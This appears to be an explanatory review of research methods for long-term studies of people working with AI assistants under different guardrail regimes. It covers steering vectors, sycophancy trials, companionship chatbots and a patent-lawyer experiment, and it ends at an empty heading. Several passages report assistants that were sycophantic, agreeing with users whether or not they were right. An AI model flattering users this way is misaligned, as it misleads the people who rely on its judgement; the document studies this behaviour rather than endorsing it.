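# How to study human–AI working partnerships over months: trial designs, outcome measures and confounds

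## What a long study of people working with AI has to measure

Many people who write, program or analyse data for a living now use one AI assistant for months. AI companies limit how these assistants may respond. An assistant may refuse certain requests, give hints instead of answers, keep a cool tone, or store nothing between conversations. Researchers who test such limits mostly ask whether they prevent harm, and mostly within a single session. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) complain that safety evaluation has concentrated on risks visible at one point in time. Few existing study designs can show how the limits affect the work itself over months.

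Suppose two analysts at the same firm, Ruth and Karim, write market reports with the same model for six months. Ruth's assistant won't draft conclusions, answers many questions with hints and keeps no notes between conversations. Karim's assistant writes whole sections on request and keeps notes on earlier projects. In the second week, Karim's reports are clearly better. In the sixth month they are still a little better, but when the service goes down for a day, Ruth finishes a sound report alone and Karim does not. Ruth has also stopped taking her hardest problems to the assistant because it so often declines them. Which partnership went better depends on how much weight the study gives to the quality of the reports, the analysts' ability to work alone and their willingness to bring hard problems to the assistant.

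A months-long study of analysts working with an AI assistant needs their finished reports, scored by judges who do not know which analyst wrote which. It also needs samples of each analyst's unaided work from before the first month and after the last. Conversation logs are needed to see what the assistant declined and whether the analyst then rephrased the request, gave up, worked it out alone, or opened a different chatbot. The study should also record which version of the model answered on which day. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends much of this, including identical scoring criteria for every group and counts of queries and revisions. It also warns that participants may use AI tools the study did not give them, since such tools are freely available.

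A cognitive partnership is a lasting arrangement in which a person and an AI system share the thinking on a series of tasks, each building on the other's contributions. Joint work is what they produce together, in this case the reports. Unaided performance is what the person can do without the assistant.

A long study has to measure both joint work and unaided performance, because the two can differ widely. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a ten-session trial in which 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17 learned Python, some of them with Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI. Access to the model raised performance during practice by 1.67 standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores in a group, and researchers use it to compare results from tests with different scales. If scores typically fall about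 10 points either side of the average, 1.67 SD is a gain of about 17 points, which is very large. On a test taken without the model straight afterwards, there was no detectable difference between the groups (−0.05 SD).

Neither score would show that Ruth has stopped asking. That is a change in the partnership itself, in its richness (how varied, reciprocal and cumulative the shared thinking is) and its stability (how steady the partnership stays and how well it recovers from an interruption).

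### Guardrails and models are separate things

A guardrail regime is the set of rules and mechanisms that limit how an assistant may respond. The easiest limit to add is a system prompt, an instruction that the operator puts before every conversation and that might tell the model to give only hints. Developers can also train the model, rewarding some responses and penalising others until it declines certain requests without being instructed to. A filter is separate software that checks the user's messages or the model's replies before they are delivered and can block or replace them. A router sends the conversation to another model when a message meets some condition.

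A refusal from a filter may look much like one the model learned in training, so users often cannot tell them apart. The logs therefore have to record the source of each refusal.

The regime and the model can mostly vary independently. A study can run one model with two different prompts and filters, or two models with the same prompt and filter. This makes it possible to compare Ruth and Karim. If Ruth's stricter assistant also ran on a weaker model, researchers couldn't tell whether her reports suffered from the rules or from the model's weaker reasoning.

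The independence is weaker for some forms than for others. Training changes the model's internal parameters, so a study of two versions with different trained refusals compares models that are similar at best. Routing adds a second model. If Ruth's regime includes a router, some of her answers come from that model, and the switch is part of the treatment she received.

### The quantity to estimate

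Even with perfect records of Ruth and Karim, we could not tell whether their regimes caused any difference in their results, because Ruth may have been the better analyst to begin with. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide which regime each participant gets. With enough participants, the groups will tend to have similar average skill, motivation and workload. Each group is called an arm of the trial.

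An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, and it is best to fix it before the data come in. For guardrails over months, the target is the difference between regimes, on one model, in a named outcome, after a named time:

effect at time *t* = average outcome at *t* if everyone had worked under regime A until then − average outcome at *t* if everyone had worked under regime B until then, with the same model throughout.

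For example, a trial might estimate the difference in blind-scored report quality at week 26, in standard deviations, between people working under a strict regime and people working under a loose one, with the same unchanged model. No participant can work under both regimes over the same 26 weeks, so the trial has to compare two groups made similar by random assignment.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines effects for tools that recommend decisions to people such as doctors. It compares people whom the tool has assisted on every decision up to time *t* with people it has never assisted. It also defines an effect of losing the tool, which compares people who had assistance until *t* and now have none with people who never had any. A small change lets a study compare two regimes instead of assistance and no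 assistance. The first comparison then gives the effect on joint work. To compare unaided performance, the study removes the assistant from both arms at *t* and tests which regime left people more able. This extension goes beyond what Wang and Baiocchi prove. Their formal setting is a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation on a discrete decision, and they place many language models outside it, though they expect the same concepts to apply.

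Researchers have to name the outcome they are comparing, because which regime is better may depend on the outcome. Ruth's regime, for example, could lower the quality of joint work while raising unaided performance.

### What people expect guardrails to do

Some people expect constraint to damage the partnership. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, come closest to making the theoretical case explicitly. They observe that AI now takes part in how people direct attention, weigh evidence and reach decisions. They argue that safety efforts should therefore address the person and the AI together, which tighter external constraint on the AI alone fails to do. They propose "co-regulation" instead, in which the person and the AI check each other, the person keeps control of goals and value judgements, and the AI signals its uncertainty and shows where its claims come from.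 It seems to follow that a rule which acts on only one of them can cut off a line of thought they were developing together, but this is an inference, since Gutoreva and colleagues do not discuss how a refusal affects shared work.

They also acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that turning its main concepts into measurable variables remains an open problem. They suggest two measures. The first is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's over repeated interaction, or how much the choices of one reveal about the choices of the other. The second is how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Mutual information could be high because the partnership is close or because the person copies everything, so researchers would learn little from either measure without also scoring the work itself.

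In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coin the term Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm for the psychological harm caused when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotionally charged conversation. They argue, by analogy with therapy, that people who disclose distress come to feel safe with a chatbot, that a scripted cut-off breaks this bond when they most need it, and that they may afterwards trust the system less or stop using it. They propose a staged refusal, in which the assistant states its limits early, acknowledges the person's feelings, explains the rule in plain words, offers some safe options and leaves the person a way to resume the conversation.

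Ni and Yang acknowledge that the evidence behind this is thin. They rely on an anonymised social-media post, users' accounts from earlier studies and theories about human relationships, and they disclaim any definitive causal claim. They call for longitudinal studies, and for randomised trials that check whether a gentler refusal prolongs dangerous conversations. Their subject is also emotional support, and an analyst whose assistant declines to write a conclusion probably feels more annoyed than abandoned. The distinction between whether an assistant refuses and how it delivers the refusal does carry over to work, because two regimes could refuse the same requests and still have different effects on whether people come back.

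The opposite expectation is that limits protect the person's own ability and judgement. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes "capability erosion", in which people hand over complex work, lose the routine that maintained their skills, and become less able to judge the output or step in when the system fails. On this view, a hint-only rule helps Ruth by leaving part of the thinking to her. Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, cites evidence that "cognitive forcing" (interface designs that make people think before they accept advice) reduces over-reliance, though users like such designs less. That dislike matters more over six months than over an hour, since people can leave.

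The evidence that using AI erodes people's skills is patchy. The young programmers who had used Codex did about as well as the others on the immediate test without it. A week later they may have been slightly better at modifying code, though the result was marginal (0.41 SD). Protective measures can also backfire. Ahmed and colleagues point to explanations that were meant to help people check an AI's output but overloaded them, so they relied on it more.

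The two camps agree more than they seem to. Gutoreva and colleagues also fear deskilling, which they blame on "unstructured delegation". They might well count a rule that makes the person justify a conclusion before the assistant comments on it as co-regulation. The camps differ on an empirical question, whether the extra effort that a limit imposes leads to skill or to avoidance. Ruth shows some of both. Gutoreva and colleagues and Ni and Yang argue for their positions, but neither group tests its position on people over months.

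### Why one session cannot decide

The drawbacks of a strict regime probably appear before its benefits. Interruptions disrupt work immediately, while the skills they protect help only later, when the person has to work alone. A one-session study would therefore tend to detect the disruption and miss the benefit.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an example of early results. In this one-day field experiment with 388 retail employees, some pairs had to follow a set protocol for working with the Copilot assistant. Over half an hour, 33.8% of those pairs reached a quality threshold, compared with 68.8% of the control pairs, though time of day may explain part of the gap. The protocol constrained the people and didn't change the assistant, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to a guardrail trial. It was also too short to show what those pairs would have produced in their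 fortieth session, once the protocol had become routine or they had quietly stopped following it.

Short studies can also find no clear effect. The review of learning trials reports a single lab session in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. Some had unrestricted ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with written advice on using it to learn, and some could only browse the web. On an exam without AI, the unrestricted group scored 0.04 SD above the browsing group and the advised group scored 0.12 SD below it, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The students had only about twenty minutes of practice, which is very little time for a skill to improve or decline.

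Effects can also change sign over time. Wang and Baiocchi treat the total effect at a given time as the sum of an immediate effect, which a first-time user would show, and an effect of repeated exposure. Suppose a loose regime raises the outcome by 0.3 SD on first use, but repeated exposure lowers it by 0.5 SD by month six because people stop checking what they get. The total is then −0.2 SD, and a one-day trial would have led to the wrong choice of regime. Conversely, a strict regime can start with a negative effect that becomes positive as people slowly learn to use it well. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changing behaviour at all. Similarly, Moghaddam and Alipour found that 11 of the 50 works in their corpus looked beyond a single episode. They add that a single-shot design cannot measure deskilling or mutual adaptation,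 because both are changes over time.

A long study also needs a comparison group. In the multi-session experiment *Tailored to you* (2026), participants came to see a chatbot as more competent and useful from one session to the next, and reported growing closeness to it, whichever version they had. With only one group, the researchers might easily have credited these increases to that group's version.

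### What existing studies leave out

To estimate the target directly, a study would need to last months, use one model throughout, assign participants to regimes and score the joint work. As of October 2026, no published study seems to do all four, although several come close.

*Working Through Representation* (2026) followed seven experienced users of AI agents for three months as they worked on tasks they chose, using their own model subscriptions. The study was exploratory and did not compare regimes. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) traces one person's long scholarly project with an AI system that changed during it. The retail experiment assigned participants to conditions, gave them all the same assistant and scored their documents, but it lasted one day.

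The controlled trials that Mitchell and colleagues survey assign people to different chatbots or chatbot behaviours, including relationship-seeking models in one four-week trial. Most of the trials last three or four weeks, though one lasts twelve. They mainly measure loneliness, attachment and perceptions of the chatbot, and none scores the quality of people's work. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new studies appear, pools experiments on human–AI performance, but it states that its estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention.

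A company may have run the missing study in private. Mitchell and colleagues note that private firms own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data. It is also far easier for a provider than for a university to change the rules for some users while keeping the model the same.

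## The case for controlled trials that assign different assistant behaviour

A research team without millions of customers can still control how an assistant behaves if it runs the assistant itself. The team creates several versions of one model that behave differently, randomly assigns participants to them, and gives everyone the same schedule of conversations. If outcomes differ between the groups after a month, the assigned behaviour caused the difference, because nothing else differed systematically between them.

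Other approaches make it harder to isolate the effect of the assistant's behaviour. When a company tightens its rules for everybody, the model may change in the same release. When people pick their own assistant, those who pick a strict one probably differ from those who pick a permissive one. Random assignment also resembles the way most people encounter guardrails. Ruth, for example, has an assistant that gives hints because somebody else set its rules.

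Three large trials from 2025 and 2026 assigned participants to different assistant behaviour. All three deal with companionship and personal matters, so their methods are more useful than their findings for a study of joint work.

### Setting the dose with a steering vector

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had the finest control over behaviour in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied how talking for weeks with an AI that acts like a friend affects people. They varied how "relationship-seeking" the AI was, a trait that covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user.

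A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers multiply it by a number of their choosing, λ (lambda), and add the result to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

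A positive λ makes the model friendlier, a negative λ makes it cooler and more formal, and a λ of zero leaves its behaviour unchanged. The model's own parameters stay the same, so all versions share the same training and knowledge.

To find the right list of numbers, Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector to minimise, on average,

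−log σ( d × β × [Δ(seeking reply) − Δ(avoiding reply)] )

Here Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability when the researchers add d times the vector, where d is randomly +1 or −1. The constant β controls how far the steered model departs from the original, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression gets smaller as adding the vector (d = +1) favours the seeking reply or subtracting it (d = −1) favours the avoiding reply, so the same vector works in both directions. The team trained 32 candidates and kept one for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download.

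In a calibration study, 297 people then rated and ranked conversations at strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ. Coherence showed no significant trend between −1 and +1, and the team chose five strengths in that range: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Any trial that compares doses needs this kind of calibration, because if equal steps in λ did not feel equal to users, a curve in the results could come from the scale alone.

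Kirk and colleagues compared steering a model's friendliness with setting it through a written prompt. On a ten-point scale scored by another model, one unit of λ moved relationship-seeking by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in a prompt moved it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. When simulated users demanded a different style halfway through a conversation, the prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points and the steered model by less than 0.25. In a guardrail trial, a user who can talk the assistant out of its rules has in effect moved to another arm, and over six months many users would probably learn how to do this.

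The protection is incomplete. The figure for the steered model was measured at strengths of ±1.5, which are greater in magnitude than any participant encountered in the main trial. The unsteered model was about as easy to persuade to change its behaviour as the prompted models, so participants in the λ = 0 arm could have changed their own treatment. Partly for this reason, the main comparison is between the two positive strengths and the two negative ones.

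A randomly assigned treatment can also change several things at once. On 12 standard benchmarks, most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's for strengths between −1 and +1, so the friendlier versions weren't noticeably less capable. But they were more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with users whether or not the users were right. The sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. Random assignment can show that the vector caused a difference between arms, but not whether the friendliness or the sycophancy was responsible. Similarly, if reports improved under a guardrail that limits warmth, the reason might be that a cooler assistant is more likely to tell an analyst that her argument is weak.

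### Twenty conversations over four weeks

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation, with roughly 400 at each strength. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, rated it after each conversation, and answered longer questions about attachment on Fridays.

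The trial also randomly assigned each participant a conversation topic and a memory setting. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. Half had an assistant that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half had one that started afresh each day. This factorial design needs fewer participants than separate trials would, because each person counts towards every comparison. The five strengths, two topics and two memory settings make 20 combinations of only about 100 people each, but the test of memory compares 999 people with 997. A guardrail trial could use the same design to test a limit on answers and a limit on memory at once.

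The gap between the relationship-seeking arms (λ above zero) and the relationship-avoiding arms (λ below zero) changed over time in quite different ways across measures.

| Outcome | Gap, seeking minus avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness (0–100) | +7.4 on average | Fell from 11 points in session 1 to 4 in session 20 |
| Helpfulness (0–100) | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero | Stable |
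| Separation distress (0–100) | +6.0 on average | Widened slightly |
| Perceived understanding (0–100) | +10.3 on average | Narrowed slightly |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 at the end | Asked only before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD at the end | Tested only before and after |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not distinguishable from zero | Tested only before and after |

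The gap in engagingness narrowed because ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19. The fall reflects habituation, in which people react less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. A one-session trial would have shown a gap almost three times as large as the one that remained at the end.

Helpfulness is the measure closest to work, and people found the friendly and cool versions equally helpful throughout. This mildly supports limiting warmth, but it is only users' opinion, and people may be poor judges of whether an assistant improved their thinking.

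The study measured separation distress with a single question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations had finished. Distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all arms, and somewhat faster in the friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it was probably a reaction to the study ending, but every arm faced that, so the reaction largely cancels out when the arms are compared.

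Perceived understanding declined in every arm, fastest in the friendlier ones, so feeling sadder about parting did not go with feeling better understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which is familiar from addiction research. They sorted participants by whether each kind of rating rose or fell over the month, and 23% liked the assistant less while missing it more. They estimate that one extra person falls into this group for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cool one. The sorting uses only the direction of each person's trend, so some of that 23% may have changed very little.

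The lack of benefit to psychosocial health is one of the more solid results. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any average effect over four weeks was probably very small.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. People clearly noticed it, scoring the assistant 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33.0 without memory. But it moved them only about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, and had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the assistant. We probably can't infer much from this about memory at work, because each day's chat was about a new topic and could stand alone, whereas Karim's assistant draws on notes about reports he is still building on.

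The conversation topic mattered more. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who debated policy (by 8.6 points), and the difference grew over the month, but their emotional health ended slightly lower (by 0.06 SD). The tasks an experimenter assigns therefore affect the results.

### Why two strengths may not be enough

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so most of the measures did not rise steadily with λ. People seemed to enjoy a moderately friendly AI but find an effusive one off-putting.

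A trial with two arms can't show that quality peaks at an intermediate level of help. Suppose that reports score 60 when the assistant writes everything, 70 when it supplies an outline and comments on drafts, and 60 when it gives only hints. Any two-arm trial of these behaviours could mislead, even if it were run flawlessly. A trial of the two extremes would find no difference, and researchers might conclude that limiting the assistant's help has no effect on quality. A trial of the first two would suggest that less help is better, and a trial of the last two that less help is worse.

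In Kirk and colleagues' study, averaging over the five strengths of friendliness hid a clear pattern in how often participants said goodbye to their AI. At the end of the study, they could say goodbye or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44% did it. The rate did not differ significantly between all friendly versions and all cool ones. But goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly versions, with a second, smaller rise at the coldest end. The two groups of goodbyes also seem to have meant different things. At the coldest strength (λ = −1), 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

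Adding arms makes a trial more expensive because each arm needs enough participants of its own. Extra arms may also be hard to define when the behaviour is a rule such as "never draft the conclusion", which is either on or off, unlike friendliness, which comes in degrees. A trial of guardrails could instead vary how often a rule applies, or how much help the assistant gives before it stops. It would then need its own calibration study to check that users notice the differences between levels.

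The best dose may also change during a study that lasts months. Kirk and colleagues' statistical model lets the slope of the curve change across sessions but keeps its curvature fixed. It can show the friendlier end becoming less appealing over time, but isn't designed to show the peak moving from, say, λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.2. Such a shift would matter for guardrails, because a rule that suits beginners may hold the same people back six months later.

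### One session compared with a month

To see what repeated exposure adds, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had one session of 30 to 40 minutes with one of the same five versions. About a month later, with no further conversations in between, 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey.

Some effects appeared only in the longer trial. Four weeks with a friendly version raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, relative to a cool version. After a single session, the difference was 0.9 points and not distinguishable from zero. A single session also had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later.

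Each study randomly assigned participants to a version, so each of these differences is a causal estimate. Although participants came from the same pool, they were not randomly assigned between studies, and people who agree to a month of daily sessions may well be keener on chatbots than people who agree to two appointments. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, but either repetition or a difference between the groups may explain this. Kirk and colleagues say that this comparison is not causal.

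The remedy is to recruit everyone for the long schedule and only then randomly assign each person to one session or twenty. This will disappoint some people, and the team has to pay to keep in touch with participants who have nothing to do for a month.

### Agreement, neutrality and challenge

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, separate sycophancy from friendliness, which were mixed in the steering trial. In the longest of their five studies, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, or were in a control arm with no AI. The three versions of the AI had the same instructions on tone, formatting and style, but differed in how they treated the user's opinions.

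The assistants ran on one dated release of GPT-4o, so updates could not change the model during the trial. A system prompt told the sycophantic assistant to agree with and support the user. GPT-4o tends to agree with users by default, so a second call to the model removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. The challenging assistant had a hidden exchange inserted before the conversation, in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

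The three assistants therefore share a model but differ in more than their attitude, because every neutral reply has been edited, and editing could also have changed its length or how naturally it reads. The researchers checked that each version behaved as intended by using a benchmark, scoring real conversations automatically and asking participants. A work trial in which only one arm has a filter would face the same difficulty. One option is to add a second step to the unfiltered arm that rewrites its replies without removing anything.

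Without the neutral arm, the trial could not have shown whether a difference between the agreeing and challenging assistants came from agreement or from challenge. Compared with people in the neutral arm, those with the sycophantic assistant came closer to treating it as equal to friends and family as a source of advice, with the gap between the two sources 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD). They were also a little less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although Ibrahim and colleagues had registered that measure as exploratory. They spent as much time with other people as before and were no more or less intellectually humble.

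The no-AI arm is harder to use because its members only filled in surveys at the start and end, while everyone else also spent three weeks reflecting regularly on their problems. A difference between the groups could come from the AI or from the reflection. In a work trial, the control group would need to do the same tasks at the same times without the assistant.

These effects developed differently in the two trials. In Kirk and colleagues' steering trial, the appeal of friendliness faded and perceived understanding fell. In the sycophancy trial, the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and lasted all three weeks, and people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, although neither kept any memory between sessions. The questions, treatments and countries all differed, so the results may not contradict each other, but it is risky to extend either trend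 to month six. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects in their sycophancy trial would grow or level off over months or years.

### What chance assigned and what people chose

The trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, exposes a weakness in this kind of study. MIT Media Lab's announcement, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, describes the project as an attempt to identify how specific features, such as the model's personality, affect users. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day in one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and for one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They exchanged over 300,000 messages in total.

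In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it. Participants were asked to use the chatbot for about five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked. Those who used it more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

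The amount of use tracked the outcomes better than any other factor, but participants chose it themselves. A trial can show the effects only of what it assigns, so this one does not establish that heavy use harms people. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about the trial and adds that the association is a reason to study such trajectories further. The steering trial has the same limitation because it did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty. Only the sycophancy trial varied the amount of use at random, through its no-AI arm, and it compared only 12 sessions with none.

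Statistical adjustment doesn't fill the gap and can bias the comparison. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, found that voice models were associated with better well-being when the analysis controlled for how long people used them. But length of use may depend on the assigned mode, in which case people with equal use in different arms are no longer comparable. At Ruth's firm, if a strict assistant led weaker analysts to stop using it, an analysis restricted to people with equal use would compare strong analysts under the strict regime with a mixture under the loose one, making the strict regime look better than it is. It is safer to compare everyone as assigned and treat the amount of use as another outcome.

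A null result also applies only to the outcomes the trial measured. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked the same 981 people whom they would rather talk to about personal issues. Their preferences had shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

The same paper tests the effect of giving people the partner they wanted, which trials with random assignment normally ignore. In two experiments, participants said whether they would prefer to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. An ordinary trial would have reported one average for everyone, which would not have described either group well.

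Something similar could easily happen with guardrails. An analyst who wants to stay sharp may thrive on hints that a colleague with a deadline finds infuriating. Shi and colleagues have also shown how to deal with this. A trial can ask people which regime they prefer before assigning one, then report the effect separately for those who got the regime they preferred and those who didn't. The comparison between regimes remains random within each group.

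### From short chats to months of work

The most obvious objection to all this evidence is its small scale. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total at most three hours and twenty minutes, which Ruth could easily spend with her assistant in her first week. Three or four weeks also leaves little time for skills to fade, working habits to settle or a shared project to grow complicated.

The conversations in the trials also differ greatly from joint work. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* found that the majority of the users it sampled had fairly neutral or task-oriented conversations, but the trials mostly had participants hold personal conversations and say how they felt. An assigned assistant behaviour could ruin the reports without changing how participants feel, or improve the reports even though it annoys everyone.

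Defenders reply that these were the researchers' choices and that the method doesn't depend on them. Random assignment works the same way whether the outcome is a loneliness scale or a blind-scored report, and trials of tutors that give only hints already grade what students produce. A few studies have come closer to what is needed. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared a physical-activity coaching chatbot with and without empathy for six weeks, and its outcomes included participants' step counts. The counts tended to favour the empathetic version, but 18 participants did not finish. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) also lasted six weeks, and compared people who had a well-being app called Flourish with a control group. It analysed all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, however little they used the app. The app group's advantage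 in positive mood was 0.23 SD at week four and 0.33 SD at week six. Because the trial compared having the app with not having it, it can't show which of the app's behaviours mattered, but it does show that a randomised trial can run past a month and still detect modest effects.

The reply is logically sound but a little too optimistic about what is practical. Steering vectors need access to a model's activations, which usually means using an open-weight model, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was far smaller than the leading systems of the time. This hardly matters in a ten-minute chat about careers, but over six months of professional work, people will switch to a free alternative if it is clearly better than the assistant they were assigned. Prompts and filters work on stronger models, but users can get around the rules by rewording their requests.

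A longer trial would also lose more participants. In the steering trial, 91.2% of the people who started stayed to the last session, and no arm lost significantly more than another. If the same proportion dropped out every four weeks, about 55% would be left after 26 weeks.

The schedule is the hardest part to transfer. Participants in the steering trial had to talk to their assistant every weekday, with one missed session allowed each week. This kept exposure equal, which made the conditions easier to compare. But it also prevented participants from quietly ceasing to bring the assistant their hardest problems, as Ruth did. Over six months, such avoidance may be the largest effect of a strict regime, and a fixed schedule would hide it.

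A trial could instead set everyone the same few tasks, perhaps one report a month, and leave all other use free. The set reports would allow a fair comparison of quality, and the free use would show what people choose to do with an assistant that behaves in a given way. Because the assistant's behaviour was assigned at random, researchers could attribute differences in free use to it, which they could not do if people had picked their own assistants. They might find, for example, that analysts under the strict rules were bringing half as many hard problems by month six as those under the loose rules.

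## The case for experiments inside real workplaces

The case for workplace experiments is that partnerships form under the pressures of a real job, so a trial that removes those pressures may measure something else. Ruth takes a hard problem to her assistant because a client expects the report on Friday, and she stops doing so after its refusals have made her work late a few times. A volunteer who is paid to write one set report a month doesn't have a client waiting or have to work late when the assistant refuses. At work, people also build on documents that colleagues have edited, and their manager may encourage or discourage using AI.

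Some evidence suggests that the setting affects how much time AI saves. In a laboratory study by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on a professional writing task by 0.8 SD. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed thousands of office workers for six months and found a far smaller saving on real documents, indistinguishable from zero. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since the time taken to complete a real document often includes waiting for other people. That waiting is part of the job, but a laboratory task leaves it out.

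### Patent lawyers with and without an assistant

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, describes the workplace experiment most relevant to long partnerships. The experiment lasted three months and involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Some of the lawyers, chosen by lottery, received an AI tool for drafting and criticising patents, while the rest worked as before.

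*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), a trial plan registered in May 2025, combines ordinary work with set tests. Lawyers with the tool would use it in both. Everyone would take the tests twice, shortly after joining and again three months later. In the drafting test, each lawyer gets an inventor's notes, some figures and one patent claim (a statement of what the patent protects), and must write five to eight further claims and a detailed description. They then correct two sample drafts. Two expert raters, who did not know which lawyers had the tool, would score each piece of work for qualities such as enforceability, technical accuracy and clarity.

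Market Business News, which covers a version of the paper dated 7 October 2026, reports that the lawyers with AI wrote drafts that were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90 days. Three months of practice therefore seem to have added little to their early advantage, although only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full protocol. Evidence on speed is weaker because the lawyers reported their own times. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* (2026) reports a saving of about 10 minutes out of 112 in the first test and a statistically inconclusive saving at 90 days.

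At 90 days the lawyers also reviewed a patent application without AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter that covers the September version of the paper, reports that those who had been using the tool still outperformed the control group by an average of 0.32 SD. Senior lawyers, with at least seven years' experience, were ahead by 0.45 SD. Junior lawyers had no average gain, but more of them had good results and more had poor ones.

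A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that junior lawyers gained more than seniors when drafting with the tool, but gained nothing on average when reviewing without it. Some accounts emphasise the first result and others the second, and both are correct because they refer to different tests.

The second result calls for caution because, according to the same summary, only 24 junior lawyers did the unaided review, and 7 of them were in the control group. Comparing 17 people with 7 gives a margin of error of roughly 0.9 SD in either direction, unless the analysis can reduce it by adjusting for earlier scores. A comparison this small might easily have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or an equally large loss. Autor may be right to warn young professionals about an "illusion of competence", as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *The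 economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, but this comparison is too small to settle the question.

The control group was small partly because the plan made the group with AI twice as large as the group without it. The reasons were recruiting constraints and Google's "product user acquisition goals". The variance of the difference between two groups is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂. For a fixed number of participants, this is 12.5% larger under a 2:1 split than under an equal one, so the trial needs 12.5% more people to reach the same precision. That loss is modest for the full sample but more serious in small subgroups, where the control group has very few people.

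Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. Six of the seven authors are Google researchers, Autor is a visiting fellow at the company, and the participating firms draft patents for Google. The paper does report a result that is awkward for a seller of AI tools. Blind scoring protects the ratings from much of this influence, but it can't protect the choice of tool, tasks or firms.

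### What work records leave out

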